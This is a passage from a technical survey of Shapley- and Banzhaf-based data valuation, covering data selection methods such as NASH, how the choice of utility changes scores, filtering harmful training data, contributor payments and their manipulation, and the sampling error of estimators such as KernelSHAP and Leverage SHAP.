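Wang and colleagues trained logistic regression models on several datasets after flipping different shares of the labels. For each set size, they compared the set with the highest Shapley scores to the average and the best of 50,000 random sets. On clean data, the top-scored sets were at best slightly better than the random average, and far below the best random set. With many flipped labels, they matched or beat the best random set. The researchers used the same validation examples to compute the scores and measure the results, so the experiment doesn't show how well the chosen sets would do on new examples.

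Wang and colleagues also suggest that developers check a ranking before trusting it, by fitting a function of the form above to the coalition values already collected for estimating the scores. Across 200 versions of each dataset with different amounts of label noise, selection tended to work well when the fit was close. A poor fit didn't predict whether selection would work. The check is less reliable for comparing datasets from different fields.

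A supporting bound shows that the fit improves when similar training sets give similar accuracy. But the bound is weak. Even for a perfectly additive game, it allows the fit to leave at least half of the variance unexplained, so developers have to measure the fit directly.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, trace the problem with selecting data by score to diminishing returns. The best next example depends on the examples already chosen, which a fixed ranking ignores. Their analysis uses a number called curvature, c, which is 0 if every example adds as much to the rest of the data as it achieves alone, and 1 if some example adds nothing to the rest. If adding an example never hurts, and the value it adds never rises as the set grows, the top-scored set achieves at least (1 − c)² of the value of the best set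 of the same size. With a curvature of 0.2, that is at least 64%. If the data contains an exact duplicate, the curvature is 1 and the guaranteed share falls to zero.

Chi and colleagues propose choosing examples one at a time, using a substitute for v that takes less compute and preserves diminishing returns. They report substantial improvements over existing methods, including when selecting data to fine-tune language models.

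### Keeping a score for every test question

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, keep the Shapley values but stop adding them up so early. Accuracy is an average over test questions. If v_t is 1 when the model answers question t correctly and 0 otherwise, and there are m questions, additivity gives

$$\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\,\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(v_t)$$

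Selecting the examples with the top scores maximizes the total on the left. Scoring each question separately and then averaging, as on the right, gives the same flawed total. Two examples can have the same overall score even if they help with completely different questions. In one of Tian and colleagues' datasets, two examples both had an overall score of 0.0036, but the correlation between their scores on individual questions was only 0.18.

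Their method, NASH, applies a curve to each question's total before adding up the questions:

$$\max_{S}\;\sum_{t=1}^{m} F\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(v_t)\Bigr), \qquad F(x) = -e^{-\lambda x}$$

The curve is concave, so it rises more and more slowly. It is based on the idea that the model probably gets a question right once the total credit for that question passes some threshold. Nobody knows the thresholds, so F represents the chance that the credit has passed one. Once a question has probably passed its threshold, further credit for it adds little to the sum. NASH starts with no data and repeatedly adds the example that raises the sum most.

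Take the three clients again, with ten test questions, seven from A or B and three from C. Clients 1 and 2 each get a credit of 1/2 on each of the seven questions, and client 3 gets a credit of 1 on each of the three. For easy arithmetic, let the curve be 1 − 4⁻ˣ, which gives 0, 0.5 and 0.75 for totals of 0, 1/2 and 1. (The added 1 doesn't affect the choice.)

| Pair | Sum of scores | Sum after applying the curve | Questions answered correctly |
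|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 7 × 0.75 = 5.25 | 7 |
| 1 and 3 | 3.5 + 3 = 6.5 | 7 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.75 = 5.75 | 10 |

NASH first picks client 1 (or its duplicate), for a gain of 3.5. The duplicate would then add only 1.75 and client 3 would add 2.25, so NASH picks client 3. The symmetry axiom is a problem for top-score selection here because it gives duplicates equal scores, which puts them next to each other in the ranking. NASH avoids picking both duplicates only if its curve bends enough. With 1 − 1.5⁻ˣ, it would still choose them. λ controls the bend, and Tian and colleagues found that a wide range of values worked.

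Computing the scores for individual questions takes almost no extra time, because measuring a coalition's accuracy already shows which questions it gets right. Once the scores were ready, choosing 10,000 of 20,000 training examples with 5,000 test questions took about 53 seconds.

### Results on clean and noisy data

Tian and colleagues tested NASH on small and large tasks. For the small tasks, they trained logistic regression models on subsets of 200 examples from standard datasets such as Wind, Pol and Phoneme. For the large ones, they fine-tuned BERT and Llama 2 7B on film reviews, pairs of sentences that might be paraphrases, and pairs in which one sentence might imply the other. These datasets had between 2,490 and 8,530 training examples. For the language models, they used a kernel approximation instead of retraining.

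In the main experiments without added noise, NASH beat random selection and top-score selection at every budget. On the language tasks, it also beat influence functions and two other ways of scoring data. Ordinary Data Shapley was sometimes worse than random on the smaller tasks but did better on some language tasks, whose data was already uneven in quality. When Tian and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the labels, Data Shapley improved relative to random selection, as Wang and colleagues' results would predict, but NASH kept its lead. NASH also improved selection by Banzhaf values.

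Replacing the curve with a plain average gave the worst results of the four versions tested, which suggests that the curve accounts for much of the gain. But the experiments measured what NASH aims for, accuracy on the validation questions that supply its scores, so a separate set of questions would be a harder test.

The theory behind NASH assumes that a training example never helps a given prediction in one coalition and hurts it in another. On the Wind data, the median training example violated this assumption in 0.025% of sampled contributions, and the worst in 0.16%. These rates probably make the assumption look more accurate than it is, because adding one example often leaves a prediction unchanged, and those cases count as satisfying the assumption.

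Separate scores for each question still lose information about interactions. Suppose seven of the ten questions each require two facts, one held by client 1 and the other by client 2, and client 3 can answer the other three alone. Clients 1 and 2 again get 1/2 on each of the seven questions, so every score is the same as in the example with duplicates. NASH again picks client 3 and one of the others, but that pair now answers only three questions. Top-score selection would pick clients 1 and 2, who together answer seven. NASH is probably the better choice when examples mostly repeat each other, and a developer can check which method works better by training on both selections.

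### The same data under another measure

All these methods assume that v is settled, but Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* that it usually isn't, even after a developer has chosen a learning algorithm and a way to compare models. They study three choices that ordinary model-building leaves open.

- Tiny coalitions: ordinary regression with 100 input variables has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records, so the analyst has to invent a rule for small coalitions. The software package OpenDataVal ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default.
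- The scale of the score: mean squared error and its square root always agree on which model is better, but they produce different credits.
- The cost of mistakes: one medical-style score is the true positive rate minus p/(1 − p) times the false positive rate. Moving p from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the relative cost of a false alarm from 1 to 1.5, and both may be defensible.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara from the bakery example in the first section supply data instead of bread, and the dollar figures now measure how well models trained on that data perform.

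| Way of scoring coalitions | Ann's share | Ben's share | Cara's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 53% | 33% | 13% |
| Anyone alone counts as zero | 47% | 37% | 17% |
| Original figures squared | 41% | 37% | 21% |

Squaring doesn't change which coalition does better than which, yet it raises Cara's share by more than half.

Diehl and Wilson measured such shifts on three classification and two regression tasks. They scaled the payouts to average 1 and recorded the gap between each data point's highest and lowest payouts. On a credit dataset, they varied the size below which a coalition counts as untrained, up to a tenth of the data. The median gap was about 5 times the average payout, and some gaps reached 15 times. Payouts can be negative, which leaves room for gaps this large.

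Filtering decisions were steadier. Across all datasets and choices, between 2% and 5% of the data points moved in or out of the lowest-scoring tenth, so at least half of that tenth was the same under every version of a given choice. The Banzhaf value ranked data points much more consistently than the Shapley value when the treatment of tiny coalitions changed, because it gives those coalitions little weight. It was about as unstable as the Shapley value under the other two changes. Leave-one-out scores ignore tiny coalitions, and their ranking stays the same under any change of scale that preserves the order of models.

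Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, found the same problem independently. They ranked 100 training examples twice, once with accuracy as the coalition value and once with the F1 score, another common measure for classifiers. The table shows the Kendall correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

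| Dataset | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

On the credit data, examples that look valuable under accuracy tend to look poor under the F1 score, and vice versa. The Banzhaf value was steadier on seven of the eight datasets, all but Pol. Accuracy and F1 both depend on how often the model predicts the positive class and how often it does so correctly. On Titanic, the examples' contributions to these two quantities aligned most closely in medium-sized coalitions, where the Banzhaf value puts most of its weight. This helps explain why it was steadier there.

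Because Shapley values are additive, a developer can score training examples once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, then see how the ranking changes under any weighting of the two without training more models. Suppose helpfulness has weight ν and harmlessness has weight 1 − ν. If one example scores 6 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 and 2, their combined scores are 8ν − 2 and 2 − ν, so the first ranks higher only if ν is above 4/9. Tamine and colleagues propose a measure of how far the weights can move, on average, before a given number of pairs swap places. They tested it on standard regression and classification metrics and used helpfulness and harmlessness only as a motivating example.

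### Filtering harmful data

Wang and colleagues' results support using low scores to find data that is bad in every context, such as wrong labels or garbled text. In the In-Run Data Shapley experiment described earlier, removing texts with negative scores made training faster. Harmful content is harder to judge because its effect may depend on the rest of the training data. A text about toxic gases might teach a model to give dangerous instructions if it appears alone, but to give accurate warnings if it appears alongside good safety advice.

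Adding up scores across tests can also hide a rare but serious harm. Suppose a training example scores +0.01 on each of 99 ordinary tests and −0.5 on a safety test of whether the model helps with poisoning. Its total is +0.49, so top-score selection may well keep it. NASH with the curve from the toy case could accept it too, because if picked first, the example would gain about 1.36 on the ordinary tests and lose 1 on the safety test. A developer who considers the harm unacceptable should set a separate limit for the safety test.

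Harmful duplicates can pass even a filter that looks only at safety. Suppose five copies of a harmful text together lower a safety score by 1, and any one copy alone would lower it by the same amount. Each copy gets a Shapley value of −0.2. A different text that lowers the score by 0.3 gets −0.3. A filter that drops everything below −0.25 removes the milder text and keeps all five copies. Grouping near-identical texts into one player before scoring would fix this, and retraining without the dropped data would show whether the harm was gone.

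### Paying contributors

Payments depend on the size of each score, so they are more sensitive than filters to the choice of v. Diehl and Wilson show that whoever calculates the scores can exploit this with little computation to favour a particular group of contributors. When choosing the relative weight of different mistakes, the calculator needs to check only the two ends of the allowed range, because additivity makes the group's total move steadily in one direction as that weight rises. When choosing how to treat tiny coalitions, the calculator can try every cutoff using models already trained. Someone acting in good faith has no principled way to choose among the same options.

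Diehl and Wilson want users to justify these choices instead of accepting software defaults, and to repeat the valuation under reasonable alternatives. They argue that the axioms make a split fair only if the people affected agree on how to score the coalitions. For licensing or compensation, they suggest recording how the score was chosen, choosing it jointly, or having regulators set standards. Searching for the most favourable score can also serve as an audit, since it shows how much any contributor could gain or lose.

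Contributors can also manipulate payments by copying their data and submitting it under several names. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) shows that the Shapley value can reward this when data has diminishing returns and the copies add nothing new.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) demonstrates the effect with images of handwritten digits. An honest party held images of 0 and 8, and another party held images of 2 and 8 and created up to four copies of itself. As the number of copies grew, the copier's combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell. The credits below are for an idealized version of the experiment in which recognizing each digit is worth 1/3.

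| Names used by the copier | Shapley: honest party | Shapley: copier | Banzhaf: honest party | Banzhaf: copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Under the Shapley value, the copier gains a larger share of the credit for the shared digit, 8. Under the Banzhaf value, one copy gains the copier nothing, and more copies sharply reduce its total. Under leave-one-out scoring, a single copy reduces the copier's total to zero.

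The Banzhaf value protects less well against copying if a buyer scales the credits to fit a fixed budget. A copier using two names has 0.50 of the total 0.92 credit, or 55%, up from half, because the honest party's credit falls. Leave-one-out scores avoid this, but they also give no credit to two honest people who happen to hold the same data.

Besides copying data, contributors can misreport it to raise their scores. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data, so whoever calculates the scores relies on each party to supply the right data for every coalition. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that a party can raise its Shapley value this way when models are retrained for the coalitions. The full model already exists by then, so the false reports don't make it worse. A buyer who holds all the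 data can prevent misreporting by running the retraining, and can merge exact copies before scoring, but a contributor could still submit paraphrases.

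## How far do sampling error and shortcuts change the scores?

Most published Shapley values are estimates. They can be wrong because the analyst tried too few coalitions, used a shortcut instead of the real calculation, or would get a different score for the same coalition on a second try.

### Why exact values are usually out of reach

A game with 30 players has about a billion coalition values. If each takes a tenth of a second to measure, measuring them all takes more than three years.

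No known algorithm avoids this in general. According to *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), computing Shapley values can be #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. An efficient algorithm for any such problem would prove that P = NP. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, cite a proof that the problem is #P-hard for neural networks. Musco and Witter (2024) point out in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that even guaranteeing an answer within, say, 10% of the true value is NP-hard. Such a guarantee would require the estimate to be exactly zero whenever the true score is zero. Practical methods therefore aim for a small absolute error, such as 0.01.

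These are worst-case results, but some models have enough structure for fast exact answers. In a decision tree, whether an input reaches a leaf depends only on the features tested along the way. With a fixed reference, a leaf four tests deep is therefore a game with at most four players, and additivity lets the analyst add up the credits from all the leaves. Linear models are even easier. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by the most similar training examples, sorting the examples by distance makes exact Data Shapley practical.

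Boetius and colleagues also found exact values for some ordinary neural networks, though these were tiny compared with a language model. Their method puts upper and lower limits on the network's output over large groups of coalitions, then splits any group whose limits are too far apart. It handled tabular data with up to 25 features, taking about five minutes in the largest case. It scored 64 blocks of an image in 34 seconds because the network's output was the same across many coalitions.

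### Averaging over random orders

Permutation sampling, which Ghorbani and Zou used to score filters, is the simplest estimate. It averages each player's marginal contributions over T random orders.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to be from its expected value. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) applies it to one player's marginal contributions. If they all lie in a range of width r, then

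$$P\bigl(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2\exp\Bigl(-\frac{2T\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\Bigr)$$

The chance that at least one of n players has an error this large is at most n times the right-hand side. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* uses this step to cover all the players at once. Setting the result equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for T gives

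$$T \ge \frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

Suppose v is an accuracy between 0 and 1, so marginal contributions lie between −1 and 1 and r is 2. For the errors of all 1,000 players to be below 0.01 with 95% confidence, T is 20,000 × ln(40,000), or about 212,000 orders. Each order takes 1,000 evaluations of v, so the total is about 212 million evaluations.

In practice, far fewer orders are usually enough. The inequality has to allow for a player who adds 1 in half the orders and subtracts 1 in the other half, which gives a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is only 0.05, the usual normal approximation gives about 410 orders for the same accuracy. That figure can be too low if a player rarely changes the score but changes it a lot when it does, since a small sample may include none of those cases.

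However, an error of 0.01 is large when 1,000 players share a total of at most 1, because their average credit is at most 0.001. Reducing the error to a tenth of that average would take 10,000 times as many orders. So estimates can separate a few outstanding players from the rest with far fewer orders than they need to rank the players in the middle.

Comparing two players can also be harder than scoring either one. In the bakery, Ann's true value is 16 dollars and Ben's is 10. With ten random orders, each estimate has a standard error of 3.4 dollars, but the gap between them has a standard error of 6.6 dollars. This is because every order divides the same 30 dollars, so orders that give Ann more tend to give Ben less. A sample of ten orders would rank Ben above Ann about one time in six.

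### KernelSHAP and paired coalitions

Permutation sampling uses each evaluation for at most two players. KernelSHAP, the best-known estimator in the SHAP package, uses each one for everybody. It relies on the fact behind Faith-Shap, that Shapley values are the best additive fit to the coalition values under certain weights. They minimize

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} \frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Bigl[v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2$$

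among credits that add up to v(all) − v(none). KernelSHAP solves this regression on a sample of coalitions.

Good versions of the regression sample each coalition together with its complement, the coalition of everyone else. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why this helps. Shapley values depend only on the differences in value between coalitions and their complements, so adding 5 dollars to both Ann's solo profit and Ben and Cara's joint profit would change nobody's credit. Pairing removes from the regression the part of v that is the same for a coalition and its complement.

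The bakery has three such pairs. Ann alone earns 6 dollars more than Ben and Cara together, Ben alone earns 6 less than the other two, and Cara alone earns 18 less. If one baker's credit is x, the other two share 30 − x. Matching each difference exactly would give Ann 18 dollars, Ben 12 and Cara 6. These credits add up to 36 dollars instead of 30, so the regression subtracts 2 from each, which gives the Shapley values of 16, 10 and 4.

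Musco and Witter changed how KernelSHAP samples. It favours coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full, while their version, Leverage SHAP, makes every size equally likely. They proved that a number of evaluations proportional to n log n + n/ε is enough, with a fixed probability of success, to guarantee

$$\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

γ is the squared error left by the best additive fit, divided by the variation that the fit explains. If players barely interact, γ is near zero and the estimates are very accurate. In the bakery example, γ is about 4.7. The guarantee is therefore weakest in games with strong interactions, where a single number per player is also least informative.

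With ten evaluations per feature on a dataset about communities, Leverage SHAP's average squared error was 1.4% of the squared size of the scores. The figure was 2.3% for the SHAP package's optimized KernelSHAP and 11.8% for a basic version. Even Leverage SHAP's typical error was about 12% of the typical score, because the square root of 0.014 is about 0.12.

### Fitting a substitute, then correcting it

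Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, made practical use of additivity. If f is any simpler function on coalitions, then

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v-f)$$

As in ProxySHAP, Witter and colleagues fit decision trees, f, to the sampled coalitions. They calculate the Shapley values of f exactly, then use sampling to estimate a correction for the differences between f and the coalitions' actual values. The better f fits, the smaller these differences are and the less noise they add. Witter and colleagues also fit f on one part of the sample and estimate the correction on another, which makes the estimates right on average even when f fits poorly.

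With 40 evaluations per feature on eight datasets, the tree version's average error was a third of Leverage SHAP's and an eleventh of permutation sampling's. But for datasets with 30 or more features, the model being explained was itself a forest of decision trees, which favours a method that fits trees. Boetius and colleagues tested estimators on neural networks against their exact values and found that the tree version's accuracy varied erratically between datasets.

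OddSHAP, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, uses trees only to find important interactions, which it then includes in the regression. The table shows mean squared errors, in units of 0.00001, with about 100 evaluations per player.

| Model explained | Players | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | Trees with correction | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 14 | 62 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
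| Vision transformer, photographs | 16 | 12 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Trees, cancer data | 30 | 11 | 3.2 | 30 | 0.42 |
| Trees, health survey | 79 | 350 | 62 | 24 | 5.8 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight models, but corrected trees were slightly better on the two neural networks. Another method, which assumed that no more than four players interact at once, did very well on most of the tree models but was less accurate than permutation sampling on DistilBERT. Interactions among many players seem to matter more in neural networks, so an estimator's accuracy on tree models is weak evidence of how accurate it will be on a language model.

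All these methods choose coalitions without looking at earlier results. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new pair of coalitions by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the credits. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of plausible values for every coalition it hasn't seen. This takes extra computation, which is worthwhile when evaluations are slow. In the paper's tests, the method beat the others given the same total time when each evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. It also produces error bars for the credits, though these depend on how well the Gaussian process describes the game.

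### When the same coalition gives two scores

So far, v(S) has been a fixed number. But if v(S) is the accuracy of a network trained on S, training again with a different random seed gives a different number. The same happens when v(S) is the success rate of a team of language-model agents over a few attempts.

Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A marginal contribution is the difference between two accuracies, so its noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If 2,000 training examples together raise accuracy by 60 points, each adds 0.03 points on average. Averaging the noise down to a tenth of that would take about 56,000 marginal contributions per example, even if, apart from noise, each example added the same amount in every order.

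New orders help only if the analyst also uses new seeds. With one seed throughout, the estimates converge to the credits for that seed, which may not hold for another. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a different application. Its error bound describes how close an estimate is to the procedure's average result, which can differ from the true value if the procedure measures v badly.

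In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) scored an image classifier's training images in five runs that differed only in the randomness of training, then compared the rankings. The leave-one-out and Shapley rankings were almost unrelated from one run to the next, with average rank correlations of 0.001 and 0.038. The average for Banzhaf values was 0.856.

### Why equal weights resist noise

Wang and Jia explain this with what they call the safety margin. Suppose example i is better than example j by at least τ, on average, at every coalition size. The safety margin is the smallest amount of noise that could reverse their order, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 2ⁿ coalition values.

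The gap between two examples' scores is a weighted sum of coalition values, so noise does the most damage in the coalitions with the largest weights. For a fixed total weight, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when all the weights are equal, and then no coalition is especially sensitive to noise. The Banzhaf value weights coalitions equally, so it has the largest safety margin against noise of any semivalue. With 20 players, the Shapley value's safety margin is about 13 times that of the leave-one-out score, and the Banzhaf value's is 512 times that of the leave-one-out score.

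This theorem covers scores computed from every coalition, which nobody can do with thousands of examples. The estimator matters too, and the Banzhaf value has an unusually simple one. The analyst forms each coalition by flipping a coin for every player, then estimates player i's value as

$$\hat\beta_i = \text{average } v(S) \text{ with } i \;-\; \text{average } v(S) \text{ without } i$$

Every evaluation counts towards every player's score. In the earlier example with 1,000 players, Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 212,000 evaluations in total instead of 212 million, if each player is in about half the coalitions.

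Wang and Jia showed that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue that can be written as a difference of two plain averages like this. But newer estimators also reuse every evaluation for Shapley values. In Witter and colleagues' tests on larger datasets, corrected trees had a relative squared error of 0.00009 for Shapley values and 0.00006 for Banzhaf values. The Banzhaf value therefore has a much smaller computational advantage than it did in 2022, but it is still resistant to noise.

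A ranking can be stable between runs without being useful, so Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in 13 datasets and checked whether the lowest-scoring 10% of examples contained the flipped ones. Random guessing would have an F1 score of about 0.1.

| Dataset | Banzhaf value | Shapley value | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| MNIST digits | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
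| Pol | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Wind | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Fraud | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.16 |

The Banzhaf value did better than the Shapley value on eight datasets and worse on four, with one tie. On images, even the best scores were not far above chance. When Wang and Jia instead trained models by sampling high-scoring examples more often, Banzhaf scores gave higher accuracy than Shapley scores on 12 of the 13 datasets, usually by about one percentage point or less.

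### Shapley and Banzhaf without sampling error

Nearest-neighbour classifiers allow a cleaner comparison of Shapley and Banzhaf values, because their exact scores involve neither sampling error nor random seeds. If the classifier copies the label of the single closest training example, the 21st-closest example can affect the answer only when all 20 closer ones are absent. Shapley values average over random orders, and the 21st example comes before the other 20 in one order out of 21. Banzhaf values include each example with the probability of a coin flip, so all 20 are absent about one time in a million. Distant examples can therefore receive noticeable Shapley credit but almost no Banzhaf credit.

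*Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with five neighbours on a small two-dimensional dataset, to which randomly labelled points were added far from the test cases. The original points lost more than a quarter of their total Shapley credit to the new ones. Their Banzhaf values stayed the same, and the new points got Banzhaf values of zero. If contributors were paid by Shapley value, someone could earn money by submitting such points.

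Zhang and colleagues also developed an exact algorithm for Banzhaf values whose running time is almost proportional to the number of training examples. It handled a million examples within their ten-hour limit, while the exact Shapley method for the same coalition value couldn't handle 10,000 in that time.

A version of the Shapley value was much better, however, at finding flipped labels. It set a coalition's value, v, to the share of neighbours with the right label, instead of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A mislabelled example surrounded by correct ones rarely changes the final answer, so a score based only on answers tends to miss it. For the same reason, fixing such labels did little for accuracy, and correcting the examples with the lowest Banzhaf values helped more. Part of the Shapley version's advantage in finding flipped labels comes from its choice of v, so the result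 doesn't show that the Shapley weights themselves are better at it.

### Checking a published score

A paper that cites Shapley's theorem may use an approximation that doesn't satisfy all the axioms. The table assumes that v gives the same score every time.

| Method | Credits add up to the total | A null player gets zero | Interchangeable players get equal credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Yes | Yes | Only on average |
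| KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP | Yes | Approximately | Approximately |
| Data Banzhaf's estimator | No | Only on average | Only on average |
| SCAR's grouped orders (Owen values) | Yes | Yes | Not always across groups |
| SHARP's leave-one-out credit for workers | No | Yes | Yes |

All of these are additive if the analyst uses the same coalitions for each game. In-Run Data Shapley approximately satisfies the axioms, but for a different value function v, which is computed without retraining the model.

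Credits that add up correctly aren't evidence of accuracy. A single random order could give Ann 6 dollars, Ben 12 and Cara 12, which adds up to 30, although Ann should get the most. Boetius and colleagues note that a single run of an estimator normally doesn't show how much its results vary, so error bars are also needed. The most direct way to get them is to repeat the whole calculation with new coalitions and, if v involves training, new seeds. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) instead resamples the coalitions already measured, which takes fewer evaluations. Resampling captures the sampling error, but it captures the noise from seeds only if the measurements used different seeds.

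*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found that almost all of KernelSHAP's error is random variation between runs, so repeating the runs is a good way to check its scores. Repetition is less useful for shortcuts that make the same mistake every time. *FastSHAP* (2021) trains a model to predict Shapley values directly, and that model gives the same answer each time, whether or not it is right. Estimates from trees can also stay wrong without a correction, no matter how many coalitions the trees are trained on. For these methods, a paper should compare some of its scores with exact values, or with a long run of permutation sampling on the same model.

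The measure of sampling error should also suit the decision. If a developer plans to delete the lowest-scoring tenth of a dataset, the useful measure is how many of the same examples fall in that tenth when the calculation is repeated.
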